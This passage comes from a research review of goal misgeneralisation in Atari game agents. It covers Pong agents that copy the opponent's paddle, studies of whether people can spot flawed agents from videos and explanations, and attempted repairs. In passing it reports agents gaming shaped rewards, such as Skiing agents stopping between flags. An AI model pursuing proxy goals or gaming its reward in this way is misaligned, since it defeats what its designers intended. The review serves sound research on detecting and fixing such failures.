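So neither figure predicts what happens in Pong. By the earlier rough estimate, an agent that copies the opponent's paddle misses about one ball in 20 and loses a point each time. Most of the tested agents still depended on the opponent, although the CoinRun results suggest that this many misses should discourage the shortcut. One possible reason is that the errors in Pong are small and regular, because the paddle lags slightly behind the ball. An agent can correct for that lag and keep using the cue, whereas a coin that may be anywhere produces no regular error to correct.

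### From planted cues to ordinary games

Experiments with planted cues show that learning can go wrong in this way, but they do not measure how often it does in unaltered games. The researchers choose cues that are easy to detect and highly predictive, and they report the set-ups in which the failure appears. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Even a planted cue does not always mislead, as the previous-action symbol in Enduro and the programming cues for the language model show.

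They suggest estimating how often goal misgeneralisation occurs by varying features in the test that stay fixed during training and counting how many lead to it. In Atari, such features include the opponent's script in Pong, the maze in Ms. Pac-Man and the position of the shields in Space Invaders. The 32 variations that Blüml and colleagues tested are a start, but the researchers picked them by hand, and most change more than one thing at a time. A fair count would need a list of fixed features drawn up before anyone knew which ones the agents relied on.

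## Whether people can tell a flawed agent from a sound one

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may have only its score, a video of it playing, and perhaps an explanation such as a saliency map. They usually can't read the agent's policy or edit the game's memory. Several user studies have tested whether people can tell from such material that an Atari agent acts for the wrong reason. In each study, the researchers built the flaw or the goal into the agent, so they knew the right answer.

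### Hint pixels in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, whose brightness showed which action an expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained networks to predict the expert's action. These "overfit" agents could play about as well as the expert by copying the hints, as long as the hints stayed correct. Control agents were trained in the same way, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to use the game itself. The hint pixels gave away the current action, whereas the number in de Haan and colleagues' experiment showed only the previous one.

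Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human reference. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried.

They then surveyed 31 students, who watched a control agent and an overfit agent play Breakout and said which had the more robust strategy. With plain videos, 11 students correctly chose the control agent, 15 chose the overfit agent and 5 could not tell. With saliency maps added to the same videos, the number choosing the control agent rose to 18, while 8 chose the overfit agent and 5 could not tell.

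The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. With plain videos, 21 of them said the overfit agent relied mainly on the ball. With the maps, 21 said it relied mainly on the hint pixels. Since only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, at least three students recognised that the overfit agent relied on the hints but did not conclude that it was less robust.

The survey was small and covered one game. Everyone saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

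### A Space Invaders agent trained without its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested a different flaw and a different kind of explanation. They trained a normal Space Invaders agent and a flawed one whose input had the player's ship covered up. After long training, the flawed agent reached almost the same average score as the normal one.

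The researchers had first tried other flaws. When they covered half the screen, the agent stayed in the visible half, and when they hid the bullets, it sheltered under the shields for most of the game. Hiding the shields made no difference because the agent learned where they were. The researchers settled on hiding the ship because people could not easily spot that flaw from the agent's play, so the test was deliberately hard for anyone who had only a video.

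The explanation was a counterfactual state, which is a slightly altered picture of the game in which the agent should choose a different action. To make one, the researchers compress the activity of the network's last hidden layer into a point w₀ and search for a nearby point w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′)),

where π(w, a′) is the probability that the agent would choose the alternative action a′ at w. The first term keeps the change small and the second favours the new action. Another network then draws the corresponding picture.

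The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor and asked which one. Participants then studied 20 explanations, ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own ticks, and answered again. Half the participants received counterfactual states as explanations, and the other half received "nearest neighbours", real frames from earlier play where the network's activity was similar but the agent had chosen a different action.

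| Answer | Counterfactual states: before | After | Nearest neighbours: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (correct) | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Counterfactual states also helped 18 of 30 people name the exact flaw, which nobody in that group had done from the videos. In the other group, 5 of 30 (about 17%) named it, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing both the agent and the object.

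The counterfactual states worked because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's pictures, whatever else changed. The real frames often differed in many ways, including the ship's position, which obscured the flaw. The drop from 19 to 14 correct answers could be chance, but the real frames clearly did not help people find the right agent.

The videos may have given people some clue to the right answer. Before any explanation, 36 of the 55 people who picked an agent picked the right one, which is somewhat better than guessing. But everyone watched the same two games, so the clue may have been specific to those recordings.

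### Working out a Pac-Man agent's goal

Finding a flawed agent is easier than working out what a sound one has learned to do. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) studied the harder task in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One trained on the ordinary score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

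The 133 participants watched short video summaries of each agent. Some summaries showed random moments of play. Others showed moments that were important by the measure

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a),

which is large when the agent's best action is worth much more than the next best. Half of the participants also had saliency maps laid over the video in green. They first selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) treats such choices as demonstrated trust, as distinct from the trust people report in a survey.

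| Summary | Average object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.5 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of moments mattered more than the maps, which made no statistically significant difference in either task. The maps may have improved people's written descriptions of the agents, mainly because more participants noticed that the agents depended on the area around Pac-Man, but this result was not significant either (p = 0.088).

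The maps were also easy to misread. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned which information mattered had saliency spread over many areas. Some people thought this agent was good because they assumed it was considering more information. The 19 participants with training or research experience in AI did seem to choose agents better with the maps, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

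Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested whether counterfactual pictures helped people understand three similar agents. Participants named the most important objects for each agent. Out of three possible points, they averaged 0.8 with no explanation, 1.18 with pictures made by Olson and colleagues' method, and 1.65 with pictures from a new method. The better understanding did not help them choose an agent for a particular task, such as scoring points. The researchers suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but chasing blue ghosts can earn more points.

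The comparison may favour the new method somewhat. The researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactual pictures, a rule that could not affect the group without explanations. They kept all 30 people in that group but only 23 of 30 in the group with the new method. Those 23 may therefore have been more attentive on average.

They also gave the altered pictures back to the agents to check whether the chosen action changed as intended. With Olson and colleagues' method, it did in only 17% to 18% of cases for the two Space Invaders agents. The test repeated one still picture four times, so the agents had no information about movement, which may have lowered the figure. People could evidently still find the flaw from pictures that often failed to produce the intended action, because the clue was that the ship did not move.

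In a newer comparison, people did no better with saliency maps than they would have by guessing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from four options: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants were correct 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, 28.7% with a description of the next action, 34.9% with a summary of expected rewards, and 53.0% with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life quickly, participants most often answered that it was to eat dots.

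People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In the same study, participants were generally overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including those whose answers had not improved. In the 2023 Pac-Man study, people given no explanation understood the agents less well than those shown the older kind of counterfactual picture, but were more satisfied.

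### Flaws that nobody has announced

The Space Invaders participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and they chose the missing object from a list of four. The Breakout students also had a sound agent for comparison. In practice, a user may have only one agent, no list and no reason to suspect a fault. Neither study included a pair of sound agents, so the results don't show how often people would report a fault when neither agent had one.

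*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined whether warning people about a misleading signal helped them reject flawed image classifiers. Participants, only some of whom had been warned, rated how likely they were to recommend a model. They conclusively rejected the flawed models with only one of the explanation methods, TCAV, and only when they had been warned. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that a person defines beforehand.

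*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. But it scores the methods rather than their users, who may not notice the evidence of a flaw that an explanation contains.

### Why the Pong maps looked reassuring

Delfosse and colleagues are experts, but they found the saliency maps of their Pong agents reassuring, although those agents failed once the opponent was invisible. This seems to conflict with the studies in which non-experts found a flaw with the help of an explanation. (The researchers' reading of their own maps was not a user study, so it is unclear how many other experts would have agreed.)

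The conflict disappears because both flaws concerned which objects the agent used. In Breakout, the maps were bright on the hint pixels, which are not part of the game. In Space Invaders, the ship never moved in the counterfactual pictures, although any player has to keep track of it. People could find these flaws by checking whether the agent used an irrelevant object or ignored a relevant one.

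In Pong, the saliency maps marked three objects that a good player could reasonably use. The flaw was in what the agents used the opponent's paddle for, and a saliency map does not show what an agent uses an object for. The Pac-Man results are consistent with this, since people who had saliency maps were no better at identifying goals than people without them.

Counterfactual pictures could in principle reveal the problem in Pong. If a picture showed that moving only the opponent's paddle changed the agent's action from up to down, a person could work out how the agent used the paddle. But the networks that generate these pictures learn from ordinary frames, and the training in *GANterfactual-RL* explicitly rewards pictures that look like the real game. A ball approaching the agent while the opponent is at a very different height would look unrealistic, so the picture would probably move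 the ball and the opponent together, which would hide the flaw. Olson and colleagues also warn that their method sometimes loses small objects such as shots, and they mention Pong as a game where this could matter. Neither study tested counterfactual pictures on Pong agents.

### What a score, a video or a map justifies believing

Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much each kind of evidence should change a user's mind:

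new odds of a shortcut = old odds × P(evidence | shortcut) / P(evidence | no shortcut).

If flawed and sound agents would produce the same evidence equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds that an agent is sound. A high score in ordinary Pong is close to this case, since it is good evidence only that the agent can beat this opponent in this version of the game.

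A video is slightly more informative, because it shows what the agent does in particular situations. But it can reveal a shortcut only if it includes a moment when agents with and without the shortcut would act differently. If both agents are equally likely to produce each game, watching a hundred games doesn't change the odds that the agent uses the shortcut. Selecting important moments may not help in Pong either. The choice of action probably matters most just before the ball reaches the agent, when the opponent is usually still level with the ball. For this shortcut, a better summary would show the moments when the ball and the opponent are furthest apart. In ordinary play, though, many of those come after the agent has hit a winning shot, when its paddle position no longer matters.

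Saliency maps give stronger evidence when they look wrong than when they look right. Suppose the hint pixels are bright for 90% of agents that rely on them and for 5% of other agents. Bright hint pixels are then 18 times as likely if the agent relies on them, so a user who started with even odds should now be about 95% sure that it does. A Pong map that marks the ball and both paddles is about as likely from an agent with the shortcut as from one without it, so it should barely change the user's estimate. Such a map is evidence that those objects affect the network's output, but not that the agent uses them as a person would.

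Ordinary play doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the agent's moves are mostly correct as long as the cue predicts the right action. Unless someone deliberately breaks that link in a test, it may not break until people have started to rely on the agent. Such a test would have been easy to run on the Breakout agents. Scrambling the hint pixels for a few games would probably have distinguished the overfit agent from the control agent more reliably than the students did with either set of videos.

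## Whether removing the cue repairs the agent

If an agent plays badly because it relies on a misleading cue, an agent that can't use the cue should play well where the cue is missing. A successful repair therefore supports the diagnosis, but only to a limited extent, because most repairs tried on Atari agents involve training a new network under changed conditions, and the new network may differ from the old one in more than the cue it uses.

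### Deleting the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues could try the most direct repair because their SCoBots choose actions based on a list of named objects, and a person can remove an object from that list. They removed the opponent from the list and trained new agents for the same 20 million frames. In ordinary Pong, the new agents averaged 17.5 points over 60 games from three training runs, about the same as the 17.2 for agents that received the opponent's position.

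The new agents also played competently on NoEnemy, the version with an invisible opponent. This is limited further evidence, because an agent that receives no information about the opponent gets the same input in both versions, so if it can play one it can also play the other.

The 17.5 points in ordinary Pong are more informative. They show that the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to beat this opponent, and that the same algorithm finds such a policy without the opponent as a cue. They don't show whether the original agents had copied the opponent or combined its height with the ball's, since removing that cue would fix either problem. LazyEnemy, with its frozen opponent, is a better test of a repaired agent because it changes the rallies. A pruned agent that won there would show that unfamiliar rallies alone don't cause the collapse.

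Besides the opponent, the researchers also removed colours, orientations, straight-line distances, predicted trajectories and two of the actions that involve the fire button. These other deletions probably don't explain the recovery, since most of them have nothing to do with finding the ball, and predicted trajectories might have helped the agents. A cleaner comparison would make these other deletions but keep the opponent.

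The object positions in these experiments came from the console's memory, but the method may not need such exact information. When Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to its position, neural agents that worked from object lists still learned comparable policies in eight of nine games, all except Kangaroo.

### Rewarding the agent for staying level with the ball

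The second repair leaves the opponent in the input and changes the reward. Delfosse and colleagues add a term

R_extra = Σ α_g · g,

where each g is a named quantity, such as a distance, and its coefficient α_g makes it a bonus or a penalty. In Pong they used the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, and rewarded the agent more the smaller it was.

The researchers introduced this reward to speed up learning. To score, an agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, which produces a steep shot. They estimated that a beginner has about a 6 in 156 chance of doing this, where 156 is the range of heights in pixels, and that the opponent misses 78% of steep shots. A beginner therefore scores on about 3% of attempts, or once in 33. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, that takes about 2,000 steps, close to the 2,230 they measured for random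 play. With the extra reward, a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained this way do not rely on the opponent. They report no scores on NoEnemy or LazyEnemy to support this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the pruning result.

It is also not obvious that the reward should work, because an agent that stays level with the opponent collects the full bonus for staying level with the ball whenever the ball's height b equals the opponent's height e. The bonus can separate following the ball from following the opponent only when the heights differ. It has two advantages over the ordinary reward in doing so. An agent that follows the opponent loses a little of the bonus at every step in which the opponent lags behind the ball. The bonus also applies while a winning shot is flying past the opponent, when b and e are far apart and the ordinary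 reward doesn't depend on where the agent's paddle is.

The exact form of the bonus matters. A common precaution is potential-based shaping, which pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to s′. Here Φ could be minus the distance to the ball, set to zero when the game ends. Over a whole game the discounted payments cancel, leaving

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀),

which is the same for every policy that starts in state s₀. This kind of bonus can speed up learning, but it can't give the policy "go to b" a higher return than "go to e" if the two were tied before. A plain distance bonus doesn't cancel, so it can favour the ball, but it can also favour behaviour nobody wanted. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded agents according to their distance from the two flags of the next gate, and the agents learned to stop between the flags. A further reward for speed was needed to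 get them moving.

Both repairs, deleting the opponent and rewarding the agent for following the ball, require someone to know already which cue is wrong or which is right. In Pong, researchers learned this by reading a decision tree. For most altered games on which agents fail, nobody has identified the wrong cue, if there is one, so a remedy that works without this knowledge would be much more useful.

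### Regularisation

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling made an early attempt at a general remedy in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN agents on one mode of a game and tested them on other modes built into the cartridge. They tried two standard ways of reducing overfitting: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both helped the network learn more general features, but the study was not designed to find shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues also object that such tests used more complex versions of the games.

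The earlier toy model suggests what these methods could do in Pong. In that model, ordinary training gave the opponent a share c²/(1 + c²) of the answer, where c is the relative strength of its signal. An L2 penalty leaves this share unchanged, because gradient descent starting from zero weights already finds the smallest weights that fit. Dropout applied directly to the two inputs penalises both cues' contributions equally, so each cue ends up with half of the answer whatever the value of c. With c = 3, the opponent's share falls from 90% to 50%.

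By the rough estimate in the section on LazyEnemy, an agent that gives the ball half the weight still loses to a frozen opponent by about 21 to 1. So in this model, regularisation can substantially reduce the agent's dependence on the opponent without producing an agent that wins.

### Masks that leave only the objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tried a remedy that requires detecting objects but not knowing which one is misleading. Their method draws a box around each detected object and blanks out everything outside the boxes before passing the image to an ordinary convolutional network. They tested four versions. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks turn every box white, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. For comparison, they trained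 PPO agents on ordinary pixels and on a list of object properties.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The masks helped a great deal, which is surprising because the opponent's paddle is an object and so stays in the picture. The agents given a list of object properties also received no background, yet they lost every point to a frozen opponent. Removing the background is therefore not enough to prevent the shortcut.

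Blüml and colleagues argue that the network's structure explains the difference in results. Convolutional layers combine nearby pixels first, and the ball is close to the agent's paddle when the two collide, so a network with these layers should easily learn to place the paddle by the ball. This fits the failure of the property lists, which don't have nearness built in. But the pixel agents also had convolutional layers, and they lost. Masking must therefore contribute something too, perhaps by making the ball stand out more clearly. Training pixel agents with balls of different brightness would test this.

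The last two columns also show why NoEnemy alone is a poor test of a repair. All four kinds of mask agent played perfectly with the opponent invisible, so they could find the ball without seeing the opponent. With the opponent frozen, three of the four scored 9 to 13 points lower. An agent that can use either cue passes when one is missing but may still fail when the two disagree. Unfamiliar rallies could also explain part of the drop. The results for binary masks and planes are especially uncertain, with 95% intervals from about −2 to 20 and −1 to 20.

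The best result was also only partly replicated. In the later comparison on 17 games, agents with object masks scored only 12 against the frozen opponent. They also did slightly worse in ordinary Pong, so the conditions or the trained networks must have differed. The masks prevented most of the drop in score in both studies, but only the first suggests that they prevent nearly all of it.

### When the background matters

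Masking removes the background even in games where it is relevant. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks remove the maze walls, and in River Raid, they remove the river that the player's jet has to stay above. The masked agents still scored between 4,549 and 7,188 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 3,174 for pixel agents, and about the same as pixel agents in River Raid. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the remaining features are enough for the task.

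A less reassuring explanation is that the masked agents may have memorized the layout. The study includes a relevant test on Linear River, a version of River Raid whose name suggests a straight course. Pixel agents fell from 7,849 to 6,689 points, a loss of 15%, while the four kinds of masked agent fell from around 8,000 to between 2,705 and 2,932, a loss of 63% to 67%. The masked agents can't detect the banks, so they must have navigated by something else, which stopped working when the river changed. Removing part of the input can therefore encourage a new shortcut while preventing an old one.

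### Object-centric agents on altered games

Blüml and colleagues tested object-centric agents, all trained with PPO, on the same 15 altered games that people played. The table gives scores before and after the change for two kinds of mask, for a neural network that receives a list of objects, and for SCoBots, which use decision trees.

| Game and change | Object masks | Binary masks | Object list | SCoBots |
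|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player recoloured | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Bank Heist, police cars added | 781 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, floes lined up and still | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
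| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 5,195 → 281 | 4,227 → 548 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 688 → 469 | 826 → 589 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 |

Colour changes barely harmed three of the four types of agent, although the same changes ruined pixel-based PPO agents. The difference comes from the design of the input, since a binary mask contains no colours and so stays the same when an object is recoloured. Likewise, hiding the opponent has no effect on an agent whose input never included it. Object masks preserve appearance, and agents that used them lost more than half their score in Breakout when colours changed.

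Most gameplay changes hurt the agents with masks as much as they had hurt the pixel agents, but swapping the two boxers' sides hurt them much more. Agents with object masks fell from 94 to −53 and those with binary masks from 96 to −65, whereas pixel-based PPO agents had kept a score of 57. Binary masks make both boxers white, so the side of the screen may have become more useful for telling them apart. But object masks preserve the boxers' appearance, so this can't be the whole explanation.

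SCoBots were the most robust. They lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, and their human-normalised score over all the variations fell by about 20%. Part of this robustness arises because some of them started with low scores and had never learned a precise skill that the change could disrupt. In Breakout they scored 21 points before and after the change, while pixel agents started at 391 and the expert human reference is 30.5. In Space Invaders they lost about 29% of a modest starting score, just under the 30% mark.

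Freeway is better evidence that the trees helped. SCoBots and the neural network with an object list had similar scores in the original game. With every car stopped, SCoBots crossed 41 times, up from 30, while the network didn't cross at all. But SCoBots also receive relations between objects, such as distances, so the comparison doesn't show whether the relations or the trees caused the difference. Neither helped in Frostbite or Ms. Pac-Man.

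### Learning what causes what

Another approach is to give the agent a model of how the game works. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a method that extracts the objects on the screen and searches for formulas that predict how they move. In a correct model of Pong, the opponent's paddle would respond to the ball, and the paddle would affect the ball only when they touch.

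An agent that plans with such a model could work out that it has to hit the ball and that the opponent's position between hits does not affect where the ball will arrive. Freezing the opponent would make one of the model's formulas wrong, but the rule for how the ball bounces off the agent's paddle would still hold.

The benefit depends on how the agent uses the model, though. If a neural network only trains inside an accurate copy of Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are as closely correlated there as in the real game, so the reward is no better at separating a policy that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent. The model helps when the agent plans with it, when its formulas determine which inputs the policy receives, or when someone uses it to generate situations in which the two heights differ.

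### Explaining IMPALA's resistance

IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that kept beating the frozen opponent, did so without any repair. Understanding why might give researchers a general remedy. Blüml and colleagues suggest three reasons: its correction for outdated experience, its distributed data collection and its smoother updates.

The correction, called V-trace, compares the current policy π with the older policy μ that collected the data. It weights what happened after action a in state s by a factor such as

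min(1, π(a | s) / μ(a | s)).

If the old policy chose "up" with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.25, the weight is 0.5. This weighting prevents stale data from distorting the update, but it doesn't obviously favour the ball as a cue. In a state where b = e, following the ball and following the opponent lead to the same action, so the action gets the same weight either way. Collecting data from many games at once doesn't separate the cues either if the games are all ordinary Pong. Both the weighting and the parallel games could still matter indirectly, for example by changing which positions the agent practises.

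The network may matter too, since Song and colleagues found that the IMPALA network was worse than DQN's at memorising misleading scenery. But the 2025 comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the algorithm, partly because it describes the PPO network inconsistently. The researchers also trained the PPO agents themselves but took the IMPALA agents from a public collection. Training both algorithms with both networks, on the same software, would show which of the two factors matters. Any explanation would also have to account for IMPALA's large losses in most of the other altered games.

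### Training on varied games

The remaining general remedy is to vary the game during training so that a misleading cue stops being reliable. *JAXtari* (2026) recommends this because its rewritten games can change rules, speeds and graphics without adding computation to the simulation. However, its experiments don't test the idea, because the agents trained only on unmodified games.

What training varies probably matters more than how much it varies. In CoinRun, 100,000 different levels didn't prevent the shortcut, but moving the coin in 2% of them greatly weakened it. In Pong, changing the colours a thousand times would leave the opponent just as good a guide to the ball. Training against the randomly moving opponent in *JAXtari* would break that link directly, but choosing this change again depends on someone already suspecting the opponent, unless training varies so many features that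 it breaks the link by chance.

Testing such an agent requires variations it did not meet in training. If an agent trained against a randomly moving opponent then beat a frozen one, that would be good evidence of a repair, especially if it also won with the opponent invisible. Success on the training variations alone could mean that it had learned a separate response to each. Blüml and colleagues see a similar risk that, as more researchers use their collection of altered games, agents may become good at those particular changes without relying any less on shortcuts elsewhere.
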